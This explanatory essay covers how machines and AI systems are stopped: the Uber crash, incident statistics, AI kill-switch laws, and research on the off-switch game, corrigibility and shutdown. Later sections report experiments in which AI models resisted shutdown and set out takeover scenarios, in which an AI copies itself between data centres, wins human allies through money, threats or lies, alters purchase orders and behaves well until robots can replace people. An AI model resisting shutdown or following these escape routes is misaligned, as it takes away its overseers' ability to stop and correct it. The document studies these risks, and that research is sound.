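Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard. They counted on the operator to deal with real emergencies, yet the car gave no warning during the delay. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

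A camera inside the car showed that the operator spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a mobile phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. At roughly 19 m/s, the car travelled more than 100 metres after the radar first detected Herzberg. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to respond and then braked at 7 m/s² would have needed about 78 metres to stop. People can't see as far as radar at night, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

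The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about a predictable loss of attention. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings from the inward-facing camera. The brake pedal and steering wheel worked throughout, independently of the software, but they did not help because the operator was looking at something else.

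### The button nobody pressed

People sometimes see the danger and still do not stop the machine. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, describes a death at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, and two of them briefly pulled at him before moving on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button beside the escalator until a transit employee stopped it at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

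An escalator has no software that could prevent it from being stopped, and anyone may press its stop button. Nobody knows why the riders did not press it. Some may not have understood what was happening, and others may not have noticed the button or may have thought it was for staff. We cannot tell from one case how common this is, and Perez cites a study of filmed public conflicts in which at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. Two of the riders did try to help, so people may think of pulling someone free before they think of using the machine's controls. A bystander who finds a delivery robot pinning someone to a wall may well do the same.

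Authority and prompt action are not always enough to stop a machine safely either. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed, not knowing that it was holding the train. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

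### What stops harmful AI systems?

Perez also tried to find out how often anything stops an AI system that is causing harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, which two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then answered independently for the other 1,400.

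The models first excluded 187 incidents in which AI was not central to the harm, leaving 1,213. For each of those, they recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop had been available. If no stop had been available, they recorded whether the technology or the legal authority to use it was missing. Perez resolved their disagreements by fixed rules, but personally decided those involving physical harm or autonomous systems.

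Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80% of the total. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, and government agencies ordered a halt in 58. Courts stopped the system in 41 cases, and outside providers, such as cloud platforms, did so in 34. Technical cut-offs stopped it in real time in only 32 cases, or 2.6%.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible but did not exist:

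| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

In cases of physical harm, the technology was missing about 80% of the time, while in the other categories the legal authority was usually missing. But only 24 of those 51 cases involved vehicles or robots. Another 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, such as ones that gave dangerous medical advice. Among systems that acted autonomously, whatever the harm, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, including 15 involving vehicles and eight involving robots.

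"Missing technology" can mean a missing way to detect danger as well as a missing brake. In one of the cases, a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not tell apart from the bright sky. Perez classes it as a technical gap because no system could yet detect such a hazard in real time. But the car had a brake pedal and a driver who was supposed to be watching, so the crash could just as well count as a case where someone could have stopped the machine and didn't. If other vehicle cases are similar, the machines lacked a way to recognise danger more than a way to stop.

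It is also unclear when a stop has to happen to count. Uber's suspension of its tests after the Tempe crash counts, although it came after Herzberg had been killed. A shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a small child, but that does not count because the harm was already done. If a stop had to interrupt the harm to count, the 80% would probably be higher.

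The coding has limits that Perez reports openly. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but most cases had the same answer (nothing), so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here κ was 0.46, which implies a chance agreement of about 63%. On whether a stop had been possible, the models agreed in only 60% of cases, with a κ of 0.32. The question of legal or technical gaps has no agreement figure at all.

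Agreement between the models does not prove that an answer is right, either. Perez rechecked 24 hard cases on which the models agreed and changed five. Two language models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. The finding about legal gaps also depends partly on a coding rule that put deepfakes and other harmful content spread through platforms in the legal category.

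Some of the bias comes from the database, because an event rarely makes the news if a warehouse worker presses a stop button and nobody gets hurt. The true share of dangerous situations in which somebody stops the machine is therefore probably well above 20%, though nobody knows by how much. The 80% figure is better evidence of what happens after prevention has failed.

Autonomous systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy, though Perez warns that the autonomy labels are among the least reliable in the data. Only two incidents were recorded as a system resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, but the company said the car was moving to a safer place to pull over.

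### Who has the authority?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. An introductory passage adds that the system should not be able to override its built-in constraints. This comes close to requiring an independent stop, but introductory passages are not binding on their own.

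The Act gives the stop button to the overseer assigned by the system's user. The company using the system must also suspend it if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. Public authorities can order a product off the market, but Perez points out that none of them may use the stop function. The Act does not cover military systems, and cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own laws. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (2026), so the Act does not yet require anyone to provide the button.

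The main document for American weapons is the January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to switch the weapon's functions on and off.

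A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without Congress's approval.

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which covers AI systems more generally. It would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut a system down, cut off access to it or stop inference (running a trained model to produce outputs). The secretary of homeland security could order these measures after a defined type of incident. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

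The House sent the bill to a subcommittee, and it had not become law when Perez wrote in October. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Its effect on robots would depend on where their software runs. If a model in a data centre were stopped, any robot that needs it would be unable to plan, but a robot with its own copy on board could continue.

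Unlike Regulation 157, the automated driving rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 also cover cars that never hand control to a person. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to fit vehicles without driver controls. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving, the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month.

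UN Regulation 185, the binding version for countries that approve each other's vehicles, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July that they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027.

The new rules leave more about user intervention to the manufacturer than Regulation 157 does. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists interactions between the system and its users among the subjects the rules cover. The rules rely less on strict tests and pass marks than on monitoring after launch and a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues with evidence that the vehicle is safe.

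Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. Two are Chinese, two are South Korean, and the others come from the EU, California and Vietnam. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a running system. Vietnam's is the most complete. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the state can order a suspension. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published don't say how to halt a model already in use.

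The survey understates how strong the law is for cars and robots because it leaves out rules for older activities, such as vehicle codes. Regulators have strong powers over these activities. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and US officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash. These powers take effect within days, or within minutes under California's new fleet rules, so they can prevent further accidents but are rarely fast enough to stop one already in progress.

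They also apply to a product or a company, which leaves a gap if one AI system directs machines with many owners. A warehouse can stop its own robots and a taxi company can park its own cars, but no US AI law gives an official the power to stop the system that directs them all. When the government wanted two of Anthropic's models restricted in June 2026, it used export controls, and the company itself had to withdraw the models.

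## Would a capable AI let itself be stopped?

In almost every case so far, the machine did nothing to prevent a stop. A highly capable AI might act to keep itself running, and researchers have tried for about 20 years to work out when it would have a reason to.

### Why a goal is reason enough

Suppose a robot's software has a single goal, to deliver a cup of coffee, and chooses whichever plan is most likely to achieve it. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves its switch alone, it has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee. If it disables the switch first, at a 1% risk of spilling the cup, it has a 99% chance. The software therefore picks the plan that disables the switch, although survival is not one of its programmed goals. After the robot delivers the coffee, staying on no longer serves its goal.

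The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up why a capable AI might resist being switched off with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time, so researchers describe staying switched on as an instrumental goal, meaning one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out a gap in this argument: a system may have many goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Staying on helps with the coffee but conflicts with respecting people's wishes, so the outcome depends on how much weight the system gives each goal. Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether an AI would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe for all of humanity, and notes that such a catastrophe would ruin most goals anyway. This second point is less reassuring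 when a robot is about to injure one person, because the injury might not affect the robot's task.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what happens if a machine aims to benefit a person but is unsure what that person wants. The machine has an action in mind, whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, while the machine has only an estimate. It can do one of three things:

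- Act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene. On average this is worth E[U], where E stands for the average over everything the machine considers possible, weighted by probability.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer, which means telling the person what it plans and waiting. The person then either allows the action or switches the machine off.

A person with perfect judgement allows the action only if U is not negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Compared with the better of the other two options, the machine gains

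Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative. For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a stack of old boxes. It estimates a 95% chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth +10 to the owner, and a 5% chance that they hold something valuable, in which case the action is worth −20. Acting at once yields

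0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5.

If the robot asks an owner who always judges correctly, it clears the rubbish and leaves the valuables alone, which yields

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5.

The gain of 1 is the average loss that the owner's veto prevents. A robot that aims for the best result for the owner therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even though it is 95% sure.

This depends on the owner's decision carrying information about U. If the switch went off at random, deferring would never be better than the best of the other options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this as the main difference from the coffee robot, which treats being switched off as an obstacle rather than as evidence that it has made a mistake.

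### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner errs one time in five, in either direction. The robot clears the rubbish only 80% of the time, and throws out valuables in 20% of the cases where there are any. Deferring then yields

0.95 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.4.

That is less than the 8.5 from acting at once, so the robot no longer defers. With these stakes, it would defer only to an owner who is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. The limit depends heavily on how sure the robot is:

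| Robot's estimate that the boxes hold valuables | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to an owner who errs one time in five | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 33% |
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 2 | 33% |

An uncertain robot accepts correction even from a fairly unreliable owner, but a confident one requires an owner who is nearly always right. If the robot's confidence is justified, ignoring the owner produces better results on average. The danger is that the robot may be confident but wrong, which is when its owner most needs to be able to switch it off.

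People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this. If the machine's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules what the machine would have done on its own. The machine has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when the person's judgement is better.

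Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. They also warn designers against making a machine as uncertain as possible. Such a machine would ask about everything and accomplish little, and this problem gets worse as the number of actions it can choose from grows.

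### How far does the result reach?

The game assumes that asking the person has no downside. In the example with a perfect judge, a delay that made the owner worse off by more than 1 would cancel the benefit, and a car that has to brake for a pedestrian cannot wait for an answer. The game also assumes a single decision in which the person is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, the machine might disable the switch, get the information it needs, and then decide for itself.

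Several later papers relax these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other kinds of belief and human error, and again finds that a machine has less reason to defer if it is too certain and knows that the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with an imperfect person, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not always enough, as the 5% row of the table shows.

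*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a machine and a person who can each know things the other does not. The robot should defer to an owner who has looked inside all the boxes, but it need not defer if it has scanned them and the owner has not. When each side has some private information, the machine may avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational, and giving the person more information does not reliably help. This is a serious problem with a highly capable AI, which would usually know much more about its situation than the person at the button.

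Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a little human error can give an AI reason to act without asking. In one example, an AI assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an Alice who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. Her answers might be misleading because she is lying, fooling herself or speaking over a bad line. If more than about 1.2% of them are, Rob does better by booking without asking. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a similar case by making Rob more confident that the booking is good for Alice.

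Rob might still listen to Alice, since free information cannot hurt a machine that reasons as the game assumes. But Rob could then ignore her answer, which it could not do if it deferred to her. Neth adds that some machines might decline even free information, for example if their designers made them especially averse to worst cases, which include being misled.

Neth's most damaging point is that the game may not achieve its purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a machine that people could correct even if its designers had failed to specify its goals properly. But once the game allows for human error, whether the machine lets people switch it off depends on its initial beliefs about what they want, and those beliefs may be just as hard to specify as its goals.

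### Can designers make a machine indifferent?

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already tried, in *Corrigibility* (2015), to remove the machine's incentive to resist without relying on its opinion of the person. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Such a system must tolerate people changing it or turning it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new systems it builds must also be corrigible.

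Researchers have studied whether a capable AI would let itself be stopped by considering a machine with a shutdown button. Suppose the machine expects a score of 10 for finishing its task and 4 for shutting down after somebody presses the button. It then gains 6 if it can prevent the press. If the shutdown score is raised to 15, the machine instead gains by getting somebody to press the button, possibly by behaving badly on purpose.

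An approach called utility indifference tries to balance the two scores exactly. It adds a correction f to the score for shutting down:

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed],

where U_N is the score for the normal task and U_S the score for shutting down. In the example, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so the machine expects 10 either way and will not pay anything to affect the button. If somebody does press it, the machine shuts down, because the correction is the same whatever it does next.

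But Soares and colleagues found two faults in this method. A machine that writes control software for cranes and diggers on a building site would not accept any inconvenience to make that equipment obey the shutdown button. The correction compensates the machine for any loss, including the loss of control over the diggers. The method can therefore produce a machine that stops on command while the equipment it has set up keeps running.

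The other fault is that the machine acts as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the only cases without a press are heads, so its expected score rises to 10 even though the coin's odds haven't changed. In a more realistic setting, a machine might provoke its own shutdown whenever things went badly, or interfere with people who would shut it down when things went well.

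Soares and colleagues also rejected the simpler idea of penalising a machine for blocking the button, because a capable system might look for a way to block it that the penalty does not cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread, and would rather build a machine that never has an incentive to block the button. That is a sensible aim for the software, but engineers cannot be sure of achieving it, so they add hardware that cuts the power whatever the software does.

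Earlier work on this problem ended without a solution, and some of the difficulty seems to be fundamental. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function, added up over time, can meet all five of its formal requirements across a broad class of problems. It proposes ranking goals instead, so that accepting correction comes before the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly argues that a machine's preference about a shutdown instruction should not depend on its preferences about the task. Non-Archimedean utilities are scales on which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. Such a ranking would remove the incentive to disobey for a large enough reward, but developers would still have to train it into a real system and check that it was there.

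### Learning from being interrupted

A machine can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, and it earns nothing for that trip. Trips outside therefore earn an average of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, an unintended effect of the shutdowns.

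Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Many learning programs keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the long-run reward for taking action a in situation s. After earning a reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, a method called Q-learning moves the old estimate towards

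r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ reduces the weight of later rewards and the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that the robot actually takes next. If somebody forces the robot to stop, Sarsa counts the forced stop against whatever led up to it. Q-learning uses the best action available, so the stop leaves no such mark. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that Sarsa is not. They correct Sarsa by having it update on the action that the robot would have chosen by itself.

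"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that an idealised learner, able to master any predictable environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. No real computer could run that learner, but the proof refutes the claim that every sufficiently clever learner must come to resist interruption.

The guarantees hold only in the long run, and only if interruptions are not certain early in training, because the robot still has to explore. They also assume that the designers have chosen the right rewards. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values. Developers now commonly train language models with such methods, so the proof does not cover the systems most likely to direct robots. In their model, the interruption mechanism is part of the agent, so it is not an independent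 stop.

### The shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether a useful machine can be neutral about its shutdown button. The machine should shut down when somebody presses the button, not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that suggest these requirements conflict. In these theorems, a machine's "preference" means only what it reliably chooses.

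According to the first theorem, under some ordinary-looking conditions, a machine will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down.

The second shows that a machine would rarely be indifferent between a short run and a long one. Suppose a machine discovers facts, and each run yields between zero and five, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the machine is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, one extra fact in either run would make it prefer that run. Each short run can therefore match at most one long run, so the machine is indifferent in at most six pairs and has a reason to influence the button in at least 30.

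The third theorem concerns patience. A useful machine should be willing to give up discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. But it would then also give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient machines are generally more useful, but they will also sacrifice more to avoid being shut down.

Developers could train a machine to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would give much assurance, because the machine might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training. Its aversion might also be too weak to stop it from interfering when an unusually good opportunity arises. Nobody can yet inspect a system well enough to rule out either problem.

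Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), drops the condition that a machine can rank every pair of outcomes. Machines would be trained to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Similarly, the machine would always choose five facts over four in runs of the same length, but choose at random between a short run and a long one, however many facts each offered. It would then act as if it could not affect when it shuts down. Developers train this by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same run length. This training has worked on simple programs that collect coins in small grids.

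Thorstad objects that this training removes a useful motive along with the dangerous one. People often want a machine to keep working because there is more good work to do. In one such grid, the program has two moves but can get three more by pressing a button. A fully neutral program presses it only about half the time, even if the extra moves would let it collect a thousand coins.

Thorstad also thinks the theorems leave out the most important event, a person asking the machine to stop. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting may still drop it on command. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong, and a machine that cares about the consequences should take it into account. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness when the machine trusts its own judgement more than the person's. Thornley and Thorstad disagree mainly about how reliably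 training will produce machines that care about such requests, which no theorem can settle.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) take the opposite approach and propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. If the AI gained a dangerous ability, it would presumably use that ability to shut itself down, which would warn its developers. The obvious risk, which Soares and colleagues identified, is that the AI would threaten or harm people to make them press the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this.

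### Have real systems resisted?

In experiments, some AI models have interfered with a shutdown they were told to allow, and one demonstration involved a robot dog with a physical button. Ambiguous instructions may explain much of this. Thorstad cites 2025 work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind, in which three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions made clear how to comply, and also when the models were told why the shutdown was happening. In the most thorough study Thorstad found, which covered 13 models, most of the resistance that remained under explicit instructions came from one model. That study used only one kind of task, and continuing the task would not have hurt anybody. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, which should make a wider range of tasks easier to check.

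The reply is a convincing argument against a survival instinct, though it is weaker against the coffee argument, which predicts that a system told to finish a task may treat a shutdown as an obstacle. Clearer instructions can change what the system counts as its task, and they seem to have been enough for most of the models tested. But a person who hits a red button in an emergency has no time to explain how to comply or why.

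## Do these limits hold against a highly capable AI?

Even an AI that tried to avoid shutdown would need electricity, chips, spare parts and repairs. People supply nearly all of these. If people stopped supplying them, the AI would eventually stop running, however well it had protected its off switch.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, argues in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that every major industry would produce nothing without people, as has always been the case. Machines have raised harvests enormously since the Middle Ages, but if nobody could do any farm work, the tractors would stand idle and people would starve. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when this dependence on people will end, and Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

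An AI's supplies would run out at very different speeds. A data centre that loses its grid connection typically has batteries for a few minutes and diesel for a day or two, but its chips last for years. If 9% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after seven years and 15% after 20. People could therefore stop an AI within days by withholding electricity and fuel, but stopping it by withholding new chips would take many years.

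### Could an AI do without people?

RAND, an American think tank, encountered this dependence when it studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the 2025 study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. It examined only whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change, not whether it would try.

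Nuclear war failed the test, because some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every warhead. The team could not rule out the other two, though both would be immensely difficult to carry out. In every scenario, the AI would need to:

- have extinction as an objective
- control the physical systems that create the threat
- persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- carry on without people to support it.

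According to the team, an AI that lacked any one of these would fail to cause extinction. But an AI could do severe harm without causing extinction, for example by taking control of governments and keeping people alive to run its power stations. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* similarly objects that once an AI was in control, it could make people do the work and would not need to hurry.

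Cotra reaches much the same view in an earlier issue of Planned Obsolescence. An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would destroy itself too, so its dependence on people helps protect their lives. It protects their control less, because the AI might take over the world while it still relied on them for physical work.

### Software that outlasts the robot

A humanoid's battery may last two hours, but the AI directing the robot can run in a data centre and switch to another robot when the first one stops. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an AI would not need robots at first, because it could earn money, break into computers and recruit people over the internet. He compares this to what a large, hostile population of skilled humans on another planet could do with an internet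 connection to Earth.

Karnofsky estimates the size of that population with figures from an earlier report by Cotra. Training the first AI that can do any job a remote worker can do might take 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy might take 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could then supply

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year.

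Those numbers are very rough, but they also allow an estimate of how much electricity such a population would need. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second could run ten copies. If each chip takes about one kilowatt with its cooling, 300 million copies would need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors. Nobody could hide power use on that scale, but a ten-megawatt data centre, which could run 100,000 copies, would be much easier to overlook.

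Copying the software is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second could send to another data centre in about 13 minutes. Vox points out that today's leading models run in several data centres at once, so switching off one building would not stop them.

Every limit that applies to a single machine is weaker against an AI that controls many. Pressing a robot's emergency stop still stops that robot, but the AI can keep using the others.

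### Why would people keep supplying it?

A highly capable AI would not have to recruit people to maintain its power supply, because they already do that work. A power company pays technicians to repair transformers, whichever programs are running in the data centre. The repairs would stop only if someone told the technicians to stop and was believed.

An AI that wanted computers of its own would need more active help. Karnofsky suggests it could win allies with money, threats, lies or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would see an ordinary business. Or the AI could stay on its developer's servers and pretend to be doing the company's work.

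How easily this could succeed depends on how many people the AI needs. One successful software business could pay a thousand technicians $100,000 each, or $100 million a year, but nobody could secretly hire 20 million people. Cotra wants researchers to track the number needed because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people who defect or give in to threats could be enough.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered driverless cars, doubts that the need for human workers will fall that far soon. Mines, forests and telephone poles are spread across the world, and each needs somebody nearby to do the tasks that machines can't. Lee can imagine an AI directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thinks the AI would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

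Suppliers might refuse to help an AI if they understood the situation, but most receive their instructions through purchasing systems, maintenance schedules and email, which a highly capable AI might be able to alter. A locked fuel depot is independent of a robot's software, but that independence is lost if the depot manager releases fuel whenever a valid order appears on a screen. Limiting a robot's supplies therefore requires securing the orders as well as the goods.

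### How long would it have to wait?

An AI could also avoid the problem by behaving well until robots did the upkeep. People would build the robots themselves because they are profitable, and good behaviour would give nobody a reason to stop. Karnofsky compares this with a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a real chance of winning. (This assumes that the AI has a reason to resist in the first place, which researchers still dispute.)

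The number of robots is growing quickly from a small base. The research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (*机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%*, 2026). Counterpoint expects shipments to exceed 50,000 for the full year, up 210% from 2025.

Other counts differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites nearly 25,000 from the market research firm IDC. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives 19,100 from one firm and over 30,000, for Chinese makers alone, from a Chinese industry alliance. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) takes its figure from another Chinese industry report. The highest count is about double the lowest, so if output doubles every year, this gap shifts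 any forecast by only about a year.

If R is the number of robots built this year, W the number of workers to match and g the factor by which output grows each year, then yearly output reaches W after

t = ln(W / R) / ln g

years. American electric utilities employ roughly 400,000 people, eight times this year's expected output of humanoids. The low end of Cotra's guess for everyone who sustains AI is about 20 million, or 400 times as many.

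| Growth in yearly output from 50,000 | Years to reach 400,000 | Years to reach 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| Doubling every year | 3 | 8.6 |
| 210% a year, the forecast for 2026 | 1.8 | 5.3 |

A robot that runs 22 hours a day works nearly four times as many hours as a person on a 40-hour week. With yearly doubling, that would shorten the 8.6 years to 6.7. If that robot does only a tenth as much per hour as a person, the wait grows to ten years. The table leaves out conventional industrial robots, and factories install over half a million of those a year.

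Growth of 210% is unlikely to last for five years, though recent forecasts have been too low. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for humanoid robot shipments in China that year from 28,000 to 50,000.

The bigger problem with this comparison is that humanoids cannot yet do a power worker's job. Yicai reports that demand so far comes mainly from entertainment, research and data collection, with services and industry to follow. Tao and Zhang's photograph shows a humanoid demonstrating how it would inspect a power facility at a Beijing trade fair in August, but replacing a cable in a storm is much harder. The table gives only the time needed to manufacture the robots, which would still have to learn the work.

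### Would physical production stay slow?

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that production would speed up dramatically once AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded under an earlier name, so Binder's and Karnofsky's views are not entirely independent.

The estimate uses tables in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and what machinery each one holds. If robots replace the workers, the economy can build its own workforce, and the only limit is how fast the machinery can reproduce itself. With a single industry, the growth rate would be

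g = (1 − a) / b,

where a is the share of output that goes on materials and worn-out equipment, and b is the amount of machinery behind each unit of yearly output. With invented values of 0.5 for a and 0.7 for b, g is 71% a year. Compounded continuously, that doubles output in about a year.

Binder's full calculation also gives a doubling time of about a year, or somewhat under two years including construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, presents yearly doubling as holding even under heavy regulation. Binder also argues there that competition makes restraint unstable, because a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

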